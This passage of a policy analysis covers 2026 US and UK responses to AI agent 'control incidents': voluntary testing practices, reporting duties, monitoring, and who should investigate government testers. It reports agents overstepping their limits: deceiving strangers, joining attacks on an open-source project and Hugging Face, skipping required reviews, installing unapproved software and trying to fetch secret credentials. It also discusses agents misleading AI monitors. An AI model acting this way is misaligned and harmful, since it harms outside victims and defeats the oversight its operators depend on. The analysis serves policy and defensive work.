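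Both bodies also repeated the usual advice on basic cyber security, which is good for companies. But the person who stopped the worst attack was reviewing code for an open-source project, and the institute's advice to check outside contributions carefully is more useful to reviewers like that.

### American guidance for testers

On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. CAISSI had not signed the Five Eyes guidance on agents in May. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the new document draws on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models securely and on NIST's existing framework for handling cyber incidents.

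The document mainly addresses organisations whose agents work on long tasks with little human supervision. Johnson calls it the US government's most detailed cyber security guidance for the sandboxes in which developers test their models. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, on the legal site National Law Review, is less accurate in calling it the first government effort to tell designers and deployers how to reduce the risks of AI agents, because the May guidance and Singapore's draft came earlier.

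NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) introduces the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence. In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break limits its operator has set, explicitly or implicitly. UK AISI's July case would therefore qualify, even though the institute never told its agents not to deceive strangers.

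An ordinary cyber security incident targets an information system, whereas a control incident comes from an AI system. An agent that breaks into another company's systems causes both. An agent may cause only a control incident if it makes an unauthorised payment through an account it is allowed to use, or moves a robot arm when it shouldn't.

The word "uninstructed" excludes cases in which an attacker directed the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in text it reads. In the invented Heron case, if a criminal directed the agent, the water company suffered an ordinary cyber attack. If the agent attacked on its own, the attack was also a control incident, and the agencies would like the agent's operator to report it as one. The right form to fill in may therefore depend on what the investigation finds.

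UK AISI's case raises a similar but harder problem, because some of its agents used instructions and accounts that an earlier agent had left for them. The definition doesn't make clear whether that earlier agent counts as an "adversarial source". If it does, the later agents were acting on instructions.

The NSA's own announcement adds to the confusion by describing control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts that are outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). In the full document, an incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation. A company that stopped an agent just before it reached the internet might conclude from the announcement that it had nothing to report.

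### Limits, monitors and auditors

The agencies want testers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit any mistake in their environment. Testers should give an agent only the access it needs, as in the May guidance. They should tell it clearly what it may not do and send any traffic to the outside world through a monitored gateway. They should also restrict communication between agents, which might have hindered the attack on Hugging Face.

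UK AISI's July test would have fallen short on several of these points, including internet access and instructions. It did much better on stopping the agents, which the institute did within an hour. The comparison is a little unfair, because the guidance appeared almost three months later and could draw on the summer's incidents.

The guidance also covers who should watch the agents. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test. They do so because the agents produce far more data than people could read. Hugging Face used AI to analyse the attack, probably for the same reason.

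Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying only on AI for this, but the sentence he quotes is about testing controls before using them. The agencies advise testers to attack their own controls with both people and AI systems, and to use AI in these tests only where an agent that goes too far could not harm critical systems. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports similar advice for the monitors themselves. So companies can still use AI monitors, provided that people help check whether they work.

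That seems a sensible compromise. A person can't read 70,000 messages during a test, but an AI monitor may miss the same things as the agent it watches, particularly if the two are similar models. Simple technical limits, such as giving the agent no route to the internet, help because nobody has to judge whether its messages to strangers look suspicious.

The institutes can help here without running a company's security. For example, UK AISI's red team has attacked frontier AI companies' internal monitors to find out what the monitors miss. A cyber security agency might not have staff who know how an agent could mislead an AI monitor.

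The agencies also want companies to let independent auditors and evaluators check their controls, monitoring and incident detection. Critics quoted by Johnson argue that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't use established cyber security firms. A serious incident probably needs both kinds of organisation. Cyber security firms know how to preserve evidence and trace an intruder, but they don't normally do the kind of analysis that let METR explain why 700 agents had joined an attack.

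Finally, the agencies want senior leaders to decide whether a training run or test should start, or resume after an incident. Leaders should approve it only after a structured risk assessment, and only if they are satisfied with the level of risk. This makes it harder for an executive to claim afterwards that the decision was purely technical. However, the agencies don't set a level of risk at which a company must stop, so a leader who wants to keep to a launch date can be satisfied fairly easily.

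Companies should decide in advance when to shut an agent down, including when a monitor fails or something tampers with it. Before restarting the agent, they should preserve the evidence investigators will need and check that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work.

### Three addresses for one report

After an incident, a company should first meet its legal duties, which may include reporting a cyber incident to CISA. The agencies also ask it to share information about control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA. CISA receives the legally required reports, but, as Geller noted, the White House left CISA out when it announced its AI task force that month.

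This follows the bodies' usual roles fairly closely. CISA needs to know whom the agent attacked, while CAISSI and the NSA need to know how it behaved. During an incident, a company would still have to sort its information for three recipients, though it would be required to report only some of it. The agencies also ask companies to inform affected parties and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as feasible.

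The guidance is voluntary, but the NSA "strongly" encourages organisations that use AI to adopt it, and aims it particularly at people who protect national security systems and defence companies. That encouragement has some influence on companies that want government contracts, but less on a developer that fears a lawsuit if it admits to a near miss.

### British plans and the bill

UK ministers began to consider legal duties. On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan announced joint work on agent incidents by the NCSC, UK AISI and the culture and digital department, and said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major attack like the one on Australia's health system, according to ITPro.

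It is unclear how far this work had got. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Narayan as saying that the three bodies would "develop robust ways" to respond. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), a law firm summary, says only that the NCSC and the institute were working to "consider" how to respond. A plan for July's incident would have needed to specify, for example, when UK AISI should hand control to the NCSC and who should warn the users of an affected program.

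Narayan also said that the government would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill updates security rules for essential services and brings more IT providers under them. Technology providers would also have to tell their customers about more significant incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Narayan wanted the bill to help identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and to ensure that serious incidents "can be properly reviewed".

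The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The details would follow in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry. The government also planned to limit international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, which would exclude Japan and Singapore.

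The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November. In *Cyber security*, an opinion piece published that week, Miller writes that the new AI clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

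On 28 November, Business Quarter described the bill as still progressing through Parliament, and there appears to be no report that it had become law by early December. Even if it had, the duties on AI incidents would not take effect until the secondary legislation was in place.

Miller objects that a company can't lose oversight it never had. Staff at HelmGuard, where he works, started monitoring the company's own agents and found them skipping required reviews and installing unapproved software. One agent tried to fetch secret credentials from a live system, but the company's defences stopped it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, so someone who checked only the finished work could easily have missed them. HelmGuard's business gives it an interest in more monitoring, but the example is good. Under the bill, HelmGuard would not have to report any of these actions.

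Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the October plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The November clause partly addresses this by giving the government a power to gather information, but as far as the published accounts show, it still doesn't require developers to come forward.

The summer's cases support her worry that only the victims might have to report. No law could have made Services Australia report the Medicare break-in promptly, because it didn't know about the break-in until OpenAI wrote to it. The main targets in UK AISI's case were an open-source project and its maintainers, who probably don't count as an essential service. A reporting duty on hospitals and water companies would not have led to an early report in either case.

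The government argues that it should first protect the services people depend on, then settle the details with Parliament, technical experts and operators. Those services already have regulators who can enforce a duty, whereas most frontier developers are American. Using a nearly finished bill was also likely to be quicker than starting a new one. Narayan said ministers would "legislate wherever necessary", and told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

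Some in industry shared the worry about heavy rules. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Infosecurity Magazine that regulation shouldn't hold back British competitiveness. Neal Swaelens of Manifold Security thought that compulsory reporting would achieve little unless organisations could see what their agents were doing at the time. A company can't report what it hasn't noticed, but that is a reason to require monitoring as well as reporting, and a reporting duty would itself give companies a reason to monitor their agents.

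### Investigating a government tester

None of these plans settles who should investigate when the tester is a public body. In July UK AISI investigated itself. It had the records of every run and people who could interpret them, and it published several unflattering facts. But it was examining some of its own decisions, including leaving internet access open, and outsiders can't check its account against the full records.

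It also has a relationship with the developers to protect, since they give it access to their models voluntarily, as Country News' *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* points out. A finding that Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 badly might make the company less willing to provide its next model. There is no evidence that this influenced the report, which named both companies' models and gave the number of actions by each. Its reliance on the developers is still a good reason for somebody else to check the conclusions.

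The NCSC is an obvious candidate because it investigates intrusions and can handle secret material. But it helps with the institute's cyber ranges and security, so it would be examining a partner's work and, in some cases, its own advice.

In Australia, the prime minister's department led the Medicare review, and the cyber security agency and the AI institute took part. The closest British equivalent to that department is the Cabinet Office, but it is now responsible for the British AI institute, so it would not be an outside reviewer.

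The United States has a similar problem. The October guidance applies to organisations that evaluate advanced agents, including CAISSI. If one of CAISSI's tests went wrong, it would be asked to share the details with itself and with the NSA, which now also helps test models. CISA is better placed to look at such a case because it doesn't lead either kind of test. Johnson also links to a report on a bill that would create a federal body to investigate hacks by AI.

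A separate body of that kind would be the cleanest solution if there were enough incidents to keep it busy, which seems likely after the summer of 2026. Until one exists, the tester could stop the agents and preserve the records, the cyber security agency could establish what happened to the victims, and an outside reviewer could judge whether the test should have been run that way. The reviewer would not need legal powers to see a public institute's records, because ministers could tell the institute to hand them over.

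UK AISI announced that METR would carry out an independent review. METR understands agents and is not part of the British government. But the institute chose METR and was still working out the review's scope with it in August, so METR's independence depends partly on what the two agreed. On 23 October the institute published its own study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. The institute's list of posts up to 26 October includes no review by METR.
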